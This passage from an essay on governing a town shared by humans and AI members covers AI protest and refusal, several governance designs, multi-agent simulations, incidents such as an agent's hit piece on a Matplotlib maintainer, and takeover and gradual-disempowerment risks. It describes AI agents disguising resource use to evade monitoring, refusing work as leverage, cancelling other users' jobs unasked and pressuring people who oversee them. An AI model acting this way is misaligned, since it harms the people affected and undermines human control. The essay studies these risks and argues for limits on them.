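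| Type | What the archivist does | How the town responds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | Disguises its load as the water pumps' | Penalises it and improves monitoring |
| Justified exception | Rescues failing medical records and explains why | Records the breach but waives the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Announces a one-hour breach to protest against the cap and accepts the fine | Penalises it and logs the protest as a reason to review the cap |
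| Trolling | Breaks the cap to show off that it can afford the fine | Penalises it, ignores it as a call for reform and reviews the size of the fine |

A breach counts as civil disobedience only if it is public and the member presents it as an attempt to change the rule, gives an explanation that fits the evidence and is ready to accept the penalty. A breach that fits no other category counts as a direct violation. The log is the most valuable part of the design for a minority, because the council must still answer the complaint when a protest fails to win a vote.

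Slavkovik and colleagues have not built or tested the system. They assume that the institution makes no mistakes, and they leave appeals to future work. This is a serious gap when the majority classifies protests, because an AI majority could label every human protest as trolling and never review a rule. The town should let the protester appeal to a panel with members from both groups.

AI members also make the tests less reliable. Accepting a penalty is good evidence of sincerity when the penalty hurts, but it is weaker evidence from an AI that hardly minds a fine or a short suspension. An AI member could also fill the log by having 100 copies of itself protest separately, so the town should count those protests as one.

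The procedure would miss some protests. *Uncivil Obedience*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes people who disrupt a rule by following it too literally. An AI member that flooded the council with valid objections to the budget would break no rule, so the system would record it as obedient.

### Whether an AI member may refuse

In the call for papers *The 5th Workshop on Rebellious and Disobedient Agents in AI*, Mirsky (2025) argues that collaborative robots should disobey in some contexts. Most research on these robots assumes that a good one does as it is told. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross on a green light while a car is running the red, a case in which hardly anyone would want the robot to obey.

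This case is easy because the user would agree with the robot if he could see the car. A harder case is one where the council orders the archivist to delete the records of an embarrassing scandal, and the archivist fully understands the order but thinks it is wrong. A human clerk could refuse and perhaps resign, and an AI member with a sense of justice seems to have the same claim to do so. A town whose AI members carried out any order would be dangerous for whoever was out of power.

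But refusal can also be a way of taking control. If the ten AI members run the power station and all refuse to work until the council repeals the cap, the residents may freeze. Residents also cannot easily tell a principled refusal from a bid for power. A workable rule would let an AI member refuse a task if it said so openly and gave its reasons. The rule would forbid it to secretly do the task badly, stop someone else from doing it or resist suspension. If lives depended on its work, it would have to keep working until someone could take over.

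The archivist could then refuse to delete the records but could not lock the council out of them. This would sometimes let a bad order succeed, but as long as nobody can reliably check an AI's motives, that risk is probably better than letting the AI enforce its own judgement. The same limits should apply to an AI that breaks a law in protest.

### How many dissenters it takes

Minorities can also change a norm without winning a vote, by sticking to an alternative until others adopt it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people in ten online groups and paid them to agree with random partners on a name for a pictured face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one. Committed minorities of 21% or less failed, with an average of 6% of the others using the new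 name at the end. Minorities of 25% or more won over most of the group every time. In one pair of groups, adding a single person was enough to turn failure into success. Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% threshold to apply everywhere, since people may be attached to the old way for other reasons.

The committed share needed to overturn a convention varies much more among AI agents. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with groups of 24 or 48 agents. The share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Agents running on Llama 3.1 abandoned one name without any committed minority.

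The influence of a committed minority depends on its members' positions in the network as well as their number. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using response patterns taken from four models. On a network where a few agents had many more contacts than the rest, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when their positions were random, and 35% when they had few contacts.

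By the human figure of 25%, a minority in the town of 110 would need 28 members, so ten AI members would be too few. But if they answer everyone's letters and handle everyone's purchases, they hold the best-connected places, where a minority needs only 3%, or four members. The 100 humans in the larger town could instead have few contacts, in which case they would need 35% of 1,100, or 385 members, nearly four times as many as there are humans.

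AI agents may be able to shift a group's conventions without being committed to a particular one. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an abstract shape to random partners for 40 rounds. When a third of the group were agents, they supplied 60.7% of the words in the final shared descriptions, although the group agreed less than an all-human one. When 75% were agents, agreement was strong again, but the humans had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape. People had compared it to rabbits and sitting figures, while the agents listed triangles and squares. The agents' descriptions were more alike than the humans' at the start, and the agents changed their wording less. A weaker model had less influence.

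Nobody in these games had much reason to care which name or description won. Members who benefit from a norm would resist change more strongly, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many people it would take to overturn the night cap. The importance of connections is more likely to hold outside the games. A human minority that wanted to keep its own norms would need ways to meet and talk without going through AI members.

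### Who would honour a veto

Suppose the 100 humans veto a cut to their heating and the AI members running the power station make it anyway. A court can declare the cut void, but someone still has to turn the heating back on. When every official who can do that is an AI member, the veto works only if enough of them choose to respect it. Protest also depends on the majority's willingness to respond. Rawls described civil disobedience as an appeal to the majority's sense of justice, and such an appeal achieves little if the majority has no such sense.

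Lijphart drew a similar lesson from Cyprus, that nobody can impose power-sharing on a group that doesn't want it, especially when that group is the majority. He also thought power-sharing worked better where no group had a majority, and a bloc with 90.9% of the votes has far more than a majority.

In the original town, the ten AI members depend on the humans in the same way, since the humans can still switch them off. The 45 opponents of the night cap are safer than either group, because members on the winning side know they may be in the minority on the next question and want the same protection. A thousand AI members that never expected to lose a vote would not have that reason to respect the veto. They would respect it only if they cared about the humans or still needed something from them.

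## Complete designs and communities that have been tried

Rules on admission, voting, enforcement and exit depend on one another. Four proposals try to combine them into one system, though they remain largely unimplemented. They differ most in how they would handle a case like the archivist's, where it wants 20 kilowatts at night but the cap is 3.

### Four designs

In *A democratic way of controlling artificial general intelligence*, Salmi (2022) proposes that AIs with human-like general abilities become citizens who vote, elect representatives and hold office. The society would control the electricity and communication networks, and could punish an AI by cutting its electricity. Salmi expects the AI to accept this because resistance would bring a heavier penalty. The proposal includes no hearing or appeal.

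This democracy needs many AIs that disagree with one another, so that some find it worthwhile to side with humans. It also needs AIs that don't keep rewriting their own opinions. Salmi argues that AIs would have a reason to keep their opinions stable, since nobody allies with a partner that may change its mind in an instant. That reason is weaker for AIs with enough votes to win without allies. Salmi asks whether a million copies of one AI would each get a vote, but doesn't answer the question.

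*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) starts from the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue shared goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each task into four, which gives 16 institutions, including a legislature, an enforcement body and a court. The archivist would get a warning for a first breach. Further breaches could bring slower service, suspension, removal and the loss of a deposit. It could appeal, possibly to an arbitration body with a human panel, and the rulings would build up into a body of precedent.

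A companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), adds a separation of powers, so that no agent could set the terms of a task, carry it out and also judge the result. The system would run on a blockchain with its own digital token. Ruan works for the foundation behind it and so has a stake in the proposal.

In *Self-governing systems*, Jeremy Pitt, Asimina Mertzani and Josiah Ober build on Ostrom's work on shared resources and list eight things that the rules of a self-governing community should cover. These include how members join, change the rules, keep records that nobody can deny, and appeal against discipline. Consent to the rules must be informed, meaningful and revocable, so the archivist could contest its penalty, campaign against the cap or leave. But human values take priority as long as AIs are not persons. They also ask whether an AI is working for the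 community's members or for someone outside it, a question the town should put to any company that supplies it with an AI member.

*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, by Ali Ghoroghi of Cardiff University, describes the fourth design. The design places a program called a verifier between the agents that run a building and its equipment. The verifier predicts what each command would do and blocks any that would break an entrenched rule, so the archivist's command would never reach the power supply.

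Ghoroghi works through an example, with invented but plausible numbers, in which agents settle a deal in 47 seconds. On a summer afternoon, the electricity grid's agent offers to pay an office building to cut its demand by 120 kilowatts. The building operator's agent proposes to cut 150 by cooling the rooms less. The tenants' agent can let the rooms reach 27 degrees instead of the usual 26, but no deal between agents can override the entrenched limit of 28. The verifier predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, give or take 1.2, and rejects the proposal because the rooms might reach 28.7. The operator's agent then offers to cool the building in advance and cut only 120 kilowatts. The verifier accepts this because the predicted peak is now 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 at worst.

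In the town, an entrenched minimum of 16 degrees in every home would work the same way. With the same margin of error, the verifier would reject any plan for which it predicted a temperature below 17.2 degrees in any home.

Because a verifier can be wrong, Ghoroghi would let humans hear appeals against its decisions. Wrongful refusals are harder to prove than wrongful permissions, because a blocked command never runs, so nobody can measure what it would have done. The people hearing the appeal would have to test the command on a more detailed model and look at the verifier's past errors.

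| | Who belongs | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Appeals | What humans can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salmi | Humans and AIs as citizens | Elected representatives of both | The society, through resources such as electricity | None described | Nothing on their own |
| Ruan | Registered agents and the people behind them | Left open: founders, votes or forums | A body with graduated sanctions | Arbitration, possibly with human panels | Agents' goals and behaviour, through human oversight |
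| *Self-governing systems* | Those who accept the terms | The members, within fixed limits | The members | Yes, against any discipline | Conflicting AI values, while AIs are not persons |
| Ghoroghi | People with a stake in a building, and their agents | The parties, with human approval for entrenched rules | A verifier, then audits and sanctions | Humans decide | The verifier's decisions, on appeal |

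Only Salmi's design makes AIs full citizens, and it has no appeals or human override. The other three allow appeals and give humans the final decision, but their AIs are mostly delegates or tools. None of the four combines full membership for AIs with a detailed process for settling disputes.

They also differ in what happens if an AI stops caring about penalties. Salmi assumes an AI has no interest in electricity beyond its needs. This is doubtful for an archivist that could use as much computing power as it could get, though wanting more electricity would also make a cut in its supply a stronger penalty. Ghoroghi's verifier doesn't depend on what the AI wants, provided the AI can't bypass it.

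Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* proposes a more flexible enforcer for online communities. Members would write a constitution in ordinary language, and an AI with an administrator's powers would carry it out. A large enough majority could overrule the AI. The proposal aims to take power away from whoever runs the computers. At Social.coop, a social media server governed by its members, the technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions but sometimes does so slowly or not at all. An AI might be quicker, but it would hold the same power as the technicians. The town could rely on the majority's override only if someone other than the AI could put it into effect.

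### A market with eight sets of rules

Simulations can show how a set of rules works when agents try to exploit it. But most leave out humans, and their designers usually set the rules in advance. Lee and colleagues point out that even in a simulation with 10,000 agents, the agents had cooperative goals and no say in how the designers governed them.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares eight sets of rules in one simulated market. The market's 18 agents all ran on DeepSeek-V3 and were told to care only about their own gains. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 unit of payoff for each item it made and gained 3 units for each item of the other two goods that it consumed. An agent that made two items and swapped them for one of each other good therefore gained 6 − 2 = 4 units. But an agent could also take its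 partner's goods and deliver nothing.

The market ran for 200 rounds. Programs that always cheated joined the market at rounds 51, 101 and 151, until they made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows honest agents' average total gain. Agents could talk to one another under every set of rules.

| Rules | How they worked | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Traders could hand a deal to a neutral program | 1,556 |
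| Changing partners | Agents could cut ties with cheats and seek new partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program issued warnings, fines and suspensions | 1,288 |
| Talk only | Agents could warn one another | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A trader who broke a signed deal paid 6 units | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone could see each agent's trust score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A judge fined cheats and compensated victims | 852 |
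| Private punishment | An agent could spend 1 unit to take 3 from another | 685 |

Four of the seven formal mechanisms did worse than talk alone. Mediation cost nothing to use, and neither trader could cheat once both had handed a deal to the mediator. Contracts were also meant to provide security, but agents had to propose, review and sign each one. Agents completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

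The complaints procedure shows how easily a small charge can discourage victims. Filing cost 1 unit, a successful complaint brought 3 units in compensation, and an invalid one brought a further fine of 2. A victim therefore gained 2 units by winning and lost 3 by losing. If q is the chance of winning, complaining was worthwhile only when

2q − 3(1 − q) > 0, or q > 0.6

A resident who was only 50% sure she could prove that an AI member had cheated her would be better off not complaining. The town should probably make a first complaint free and fine only people who knowingly make false complaints.

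Ng and Shen then tried to wreck the mediated market with saboteurs that ran on the same language model. The most successful saboteurs combined mentions of real trades, which honest agents could check, with uncheckable claims about a partner's motives. They also made attractive offers and then cheated. Honest agents' gains fell by 13.3%, but the market survived.

These figures come from one run for each set of rules and each type of saboteur. The first saboteurs raised honest agents' gains by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs increased trade in the market, but if the rise was due to chance, a fall of 13.3% could be too. The gap between mediation and the second-best rules is only 15%. The last two places in the table are probably more reliable, because their totals are far below the rest.

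### Agreeing on how much to fish

Agents in a market can avoid a cheat by trading with someone else, but they can't avoid the harm when someone depletes a resource they all depend on. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues simulated this problem in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented at a 2026 conference. Agents fished for up to 50 rounds without knowing exactly how their choices would affect the stock. They could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another and could see how others had fared. After each round, they proposed limits on fishing and voted on them. A group failed when the fish ran out or an agent starved.

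The study tested seven language models. Groups of the larger models tended to last longer in a poor lake if they started with unselfish norms. In a rich lake, unselfish groups of smaller models sometimes caught too little and starved. So a norm of restraint can be as harmful as greed if nobody revises it when conditions change.

The researchers also removed parts of the system in tests with three of the models. Groups lasted 27 rounds on average when they could vote on a norm but not learn from the success of others. They lasted about 18 rounds when they could learn from others but not vote, and 16 when they could do neither. Copying whoever is doing best is risky when that agent is overfishing. For the town, this is some evidence for agreeing on a cap rather than leaving members to learn from their neighbours.

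The study provides less evidence about punishment. Cooperation collapsed faster when Gupta and colleagues switched punishment off, but they ran that test on simple rule-based programs that copied their more successful peers, so it doesn't show that punishment helped the language models.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The town's residents could each have their own AI delegate or share one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios where several users wanted things they couldn't all have.

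In one set of scenarios, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could send messages and 7% if they couldn't. Larger teams often did very little. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

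In another set, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering only 47–67% of the time. The researchers then reran failed attempts with Opus 5. When the agent couldn't order until it had read its messages, 73% of these attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without that restriction. Putting one agent in charge of the order hardly helped.

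Separate agents could outperform a coordinator if they had better procedures. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams found a suitable appointment for 70.5% of urgent patients, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. The teams' rate rose to 95.3% when they were clearly told to book patients the same day and act on what other callers said.

The town could avoid confusion without having a single AI speak for everyone. Separate delegates might do nearly as well if they had to read all objections before dividing the electricity. A single AI would know every resident's needs and decide whose came first, which is a lot of power to give one member.

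Good results for the group can also hide bad treatment of individuals. In the computing scenarios, the GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times a run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs without it. If the town were scored the same way, an AI member that switched off a neighbour's heater to run something more valuable would raise the score.

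One experiment that included humans found a similar problem. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 240 people shared simulated roads with AI agents. After both received the same warning, the agents avoided the emptier road while the people took it. Mixed groups did better overall than agent-only groups, but where agents were numerous, the agents averaged 80 minutes a trip and the people 44. The town should record results separately for its human and AI members, since an overall average could hide a large gap favoring either group.

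### Platforms where agents meet

OpenClaw is free software that lets people run their own AI agents. The agents can install add-ons, called skills, from a public library and post on Moltbook, a discussion site made for them. Ruan reports that more than 770,000 agents registered on Moltbook, but only about 90,700, or 12%, were active during the weeks researchers studied. The agents began to take on different roles and caution one another about risky behaviour, but they succeeded at only 6.7% of tasks that required cooperation.

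There were few formal rules. Ruan checked OpenClaw against 64 functions derived from Parsons's theory and found at most about 12 of them (19%). The low score partly reflects the choice of checklist, since nobody designed OpenClaw around Parsons's theory. But there were also practical failures. A leak at Moltbook exposed 1.5 million of the secret keys that agents use to identify themselves, and attackers placed 1,184 malicious skills in the library. After a clean-up, about 3,500 of the 10,700 skills published by then were still available.

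Ruan blames a lack of institutions for these incidents. That is fair for the malicious skills, which a check before publication might have caught. The leak looks more like ordinary bad security, and a court for agents would not have prevented it.

### Open-source projects

Free software projects have had to decide whether to accept work from AI agents. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, banned contributions made with the help of AI tools. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of that system, allow people to use AI to write code, but only a human can sign off on the code and take responsibility for it.

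A dispute at Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing graphs, shows that people who enforce such a rule can be attacked for it. In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change meant to make the software faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the project, rejected it. The project wanted a human who understood each contribution, and it had set this task aside for beginners. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then published an article that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice. The agent later apologised, and the rejection stood.

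The rule held, but one volunteer suffered the consequences of applying it. If the town let a single resident turn down requests from AI members, several of them might treat that resident the same way at once. A panel that announced its decisions jointly would be harder to intimidate.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia probably has the most developed rules for humans and software working together. Bots have edited its English edition for more than twenty years. Each needs a human operator and approval from a group of volunteers, who usually ask for a trial first. Administrators can block any bot that misbehaves or lacks approval.

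In March 2026, Wikipedia editors applied these rules to an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. It belonged to Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, and researched and wrote articles by itself, according to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026). Gizmodo quotes the agent as saying that it was told to edit Wikipedia but chose the subjects itself. A volunteer called SecretSpectre noticed the articles and contacted the agent, which immediately admitted that it was an AI. Another editor, Ilyas Lebleu, then blocked it for running without approval, according to ForkLog.

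The agent accepted that it had broken the approval rule and called the block fair. It objected to how editors had questioned it and to one editor's attempt to use a "killswitch" meant to stop agents that run on Claude. It complained on its blog and filed a formal complaint about the editors' conduct, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. The formal complaint procedure was designed for human members, and the agent had no recognised standing.

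Wikipedia's editors also tightened their rules on AI-written text. The earlier guideline banned only new articles that a model wrote from scratch. Under the new one, editors may still ask a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they check the results and the model adds no content, according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Lebleu proposed the change. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* reports that the vote was 40 to 2 and that TomWikiAssist did not prompt the change.

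Wikipedia had most of the parts the paper designs call for, and they worked together. It had an admission procedure, a rule everyone could look up, people who watched for breaches, and a vote on changing the rules. But only humans voted, and the person who blocked the agent, TomWikiAssist, also proposed the stricter guideline. That is acceptable for a website whose bots are tools, but it would be harder to defend if the agent were a member with interests of its own.

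Enforcement was also easy in this case. The agent edited openly and told the truth when an editor asked what it was, yet it had been editing for weeks by then. Lebleu warned that other agents have an interest in hiding what they are. Humans control Wikipedia's accounts and servers, so the agent could protest the block but had no obvious way to lift it.

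## What happens to the rules as AI members grow stronger

The town's rules, like Wikipedia's, depend on humans controlling the machines. If everyone expects humans to lose that control within a few years, that expectation alone can cause a conflict today, even if all 110 members would prefer peace.

### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is nearly always some division of them that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave reasons why rational states fight anyway. One is that each side hides its true strength and has an incentive to bluff. Another is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see a better deal than war but can't trust each other to keep it. This can happen when one side expects to become much stronger. That side would like to promise not to exploit its later strength,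 and the other would like to accept, but Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that both know the promise would be worthless by then.

Suppose the town has 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year. If the humans and the AI members fight this year, the humans have a 70% chance of winning. The winner takes both years' units, and each side loses 20 units in the fighting. On average, fighting would leave the humans with 120 units (0.7 × 200 − 20) and the AI members with 40 (0.3 × 200 − 20).

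By next year, the AI members would have a 90% chance of winning a fight. Humans who fought then could expect 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, so they would accept any offer, even nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to humans, which they would get only by taking everything this year. They do better by fighting now, which leaves the two sides with 160 units between them instead of 200.

The AI members would want to prevent a conflict. If they could bind themselves to leave the humans 30 units next year, the humans could have 130 units in total and the AI members 70, which is better for both than fighting. But without a way to bind themselves, the AI members could offer nothing next year, and the humans would have to accept it.

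This assumes that the AI members set next year's terms. If the humans set them, they could keep 30 units, because the AI members would accept 70, which is all they could expect from fighting. A rule that reliably gave humans the final offer would then be enough to prevent a fight, but it would fail if each side lost only 10 units by fighting.

| What the humans can expect | Fighting costs 20 each | Fighting costs 10 each |
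|---|---|---|
| Fighting this year | 120 | 130 |
| Peace, if AI members set next year's terms | At most 100 | At most 100 |
| Peace, if humans set next year's terms | At most 130 | At most 120 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. Let A be what the AI members can secure by fighting now, A′ what they can secure by fighting next year, H what the humans can secure by fighting now, and B everything there is to divide. Leaving out any discount for later gains, peace breaks down when

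A′ − A > B − (A + H)

The left side is how much the AI members gain by waiting, and the right side is how much a conflict now would waste. If the humans and the AI members would each lose 20 units by fighting, a conflict wastes 40 units, more than the 70 − 40 = 30 that the AI members gain by waiting. If each would lose only 10, the gain is still 30 but a conflict wastes only 20, so no offer that the AI members would later honour can satisfy the humans. A less destructive way of shutting AI members down could therefore tempt humans to use it early.

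### Slowing the shift

The most direct remedy is to slow the shift in the balance of power. If the AI members' chance of winning rose only to 50% next year, the humans could expect 30 units from fighting then, and the AI members would have to offer them at least that much. Peace would be worth up to 130 units to the humans, so they would have no reason to attack.

How slow the change must be depends on how much of the future is at stake. Suppose there are 100 units to divide in each of N years, the AI members always set the terms, and fighting costs 20 each. Humans with a 70% chance of winning now do better by attacking if that chance will fall within a year by more than

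0.3 / (N − 1)

With two years at stake, this is 30 percentage points. With 11 years, it is only 3.

Slowing down also requires cooperation among humans. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. If a neighbouring town refuses to slow its AI, the residents may fear falling behind it more than they fear their own AI members.

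### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that developers slow down together and agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman want limits even for perfectly aligned AI, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

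The proposal leaves out much of what would make it enforceable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or describe what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal does suggest a measure, perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier.

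Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the n words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower perplexity. The logarithm of perplexity is called pretraining loss, after the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that pretraining loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

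Progress on this measure has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A town that based its plans on the earlier trend would have much less time than it expected.

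Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but objected to relying on loss alone because it does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

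Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a difficulty and proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements, so their views are closer than the exchange might suggest.

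Perplexity is also an odd way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans, although those models were far worse than humans at most work. Perplexity can show that one model is ahead of another, but someone still has to decide how large a lead over people is too large.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of cheating such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give some correct words a probability of zero. Auditors would easily catch this, but they might miss subtler tricks or disagree about what counted as cheating.

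Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers could keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If the limit then ended or someone broke it, capabilities could jump. Under Powell's condition this is a serious drawback, because such a jump could produce the sudden shift in power that makes conflict likely. They suggest limiting research on training methods too. They still support a perplexity limit by itself, if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would provide time and developers could improve it later. That seems right, as long as any relaxation is gradual.

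### Other ways to make a promise believable

Humans could hand over power in steps, giving the AI members the archives first, then the water pumps, and the power station last. Before each step, the AI members would have a reason to behave well, because the humans could still refuse to take it. But this incentive disappears with the last step, and an AI that planned to break its promises would behave perfectly until then. Fearon also warned that each concession that shifts the balance of power makes the next one harder to refuse. For example, an AI member that controls the pumps can bargain harder for the power station. The town could reduce this risk by handing over tasks that confer little power and keeping the means to take them back.

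An outside guarantor could promise to punish whichever side broke the agreement. Barbara Walter found in *Committing to Peace* (2002) that the parties to civil wars were much more likely to carry out a settlement when an outside power guaranteed their safety. But guarantors have their own interests. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the Cypriot constitution of 1960. In 1974, after Greece's military rulers backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, citing its rights as a guarantor, and Turkish troops are still there.

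A guarantor for the town would also have to remain stronger than the AI members. A human government might weaken relative to them at the same rate as the residents. An AI guarantor might stay strong enough, but the residents would then depend on it to keep its promise. Several guarantors from rival developers would be safer than one, unless they could gain more by dividing the town among themselves.

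The most ambitious remedy is to build AI members whose commitments others can check. A state can't prove what its next government will do, but engineers could in principle inspect an AI's weights and training and confirm that it would still share when it no longer had to. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large model. The check would also have to cover later changes to the AI and any successors it builds, since these might lack the commitment. If such checks ever worked, they would address the cause of the problem. Slowing the shift is more useful for now, partly because it would give researchers time to develop the checks.

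### Losing influence without a conflict

A shift in power slow enough to prevent a fight can still leave humans with almost no power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen even if no AI attacks people or plans to. It argues that states and economies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can supply these things, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if every law protecting them stays in force.

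Suppose the residents now pay 600 of the 1,000 units in the town's budget. If they stopped paying, the town couldn't run its school or its power station, so the council has to listen to them. Ten years later, businesses run by AI members have grown so much that the budget is 20,000 units, and the residents pay 200 of them. A tax strike would then cost the town 1% of its revenue.

The residents still have all their votes and vetoes. But the council may take two years to answer a complaint about cold homes, and AI officials may write budgets too complicated for any resident to know what to veto. Some human police officers might have refused to evict a family in winter, but the AI officers who replace them might always obey. Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to reinforce one another. As AI businesses grow richer, they can influence politics and culture more, and the resulting policies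 and attitudes help them grow further.

Countries with oil are a partial precedent, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many citizens. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, although later researchers have disputed that oil was the cause. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which offers some hope for a town that builds good institutions early. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers.

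*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) warns that AI could push free societies out of what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call the "narrow corridor" between a state too strong for its citizens to restrain and one too weak to govern. AI could give the town council enough surveillance to ignore the residents, or make private AI-run businesses powerful enough to ignore the council. Bullock and colleagues want human oversight to remain meaningful when AI takes over officials' decisions, but this requires overseers who understand those decisions well enough to reverse them.

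One reply is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians seek their support because they vote, and many live on investments. Human residents could likewise vote and live on shares in the AI businesses. But pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and who run the courts that protect pensions. If AI members ran the courts and nobody in power expected to become a human resident, those residents' shares and votes would be less secure.

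A stronger reply is that people would have capable AI on their side. If each resident had a loyal AI delegate, it could read the 10,000-page budget, explain its effects on her and organise opposition before the council voted. This could work very well if the delegates really were loyal. However, a resident who checks her delegate's decisions will be slower than a neighbour who doesn't, so competition may push everyone to stop checking. The delegates would then run the town on the residents' behalf, and the residents might not notice if the delegates began to run it badly.

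If the change is gradual, people could also see it coming and use their votes while votes still work. But each step may look like an improvement. A cheaper clinic and a faster permit office are hard to vote against, even if together they leave no human able to run either. The town could track the overall effect by publishing how much of its revenue depends on residents and how many decisions humans have reversed. It could also have residents run the power station without AI help for one day a year.

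### Fixing the rules or leaving them open

If the residents' bargaining power is going to decline, they have a reason to entrench good rules now, but they might entrench bad ones too. The philosopher William MacAskill warned in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that advanced AI could make a society's values permanent, because software doesn't age and can copy its goals exactly. He would rather keep many futures possible so that people can go on learning what is right. But he recognised that, paradoxically, a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent anyone from locking in everything else.

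The United States Constitution shows the value of giving a rule an end date. It prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and even an amendment could not lift this restriction earlier. Congress passed a ban that took effect on the first day allowed. The Constitution's other protections for slavery had no end date, and it took a civil war to remove them.

A rough calculation helps to show which rules to entrench. Suppose a rule is worth 10 units a year if it is sound and costs 10 a year if it is a mistake, and there is a 20% chance that it is a mistake. Over 30 years, entrenching it is worth 0.8 × 300 − 0.2 × 300 = 180 units. If the town leaves it open, members can correct a mistake after five years, but there is a probability r that stronger members will abolish a sound rule at the same point. The open rule is then worth

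280 − 200r

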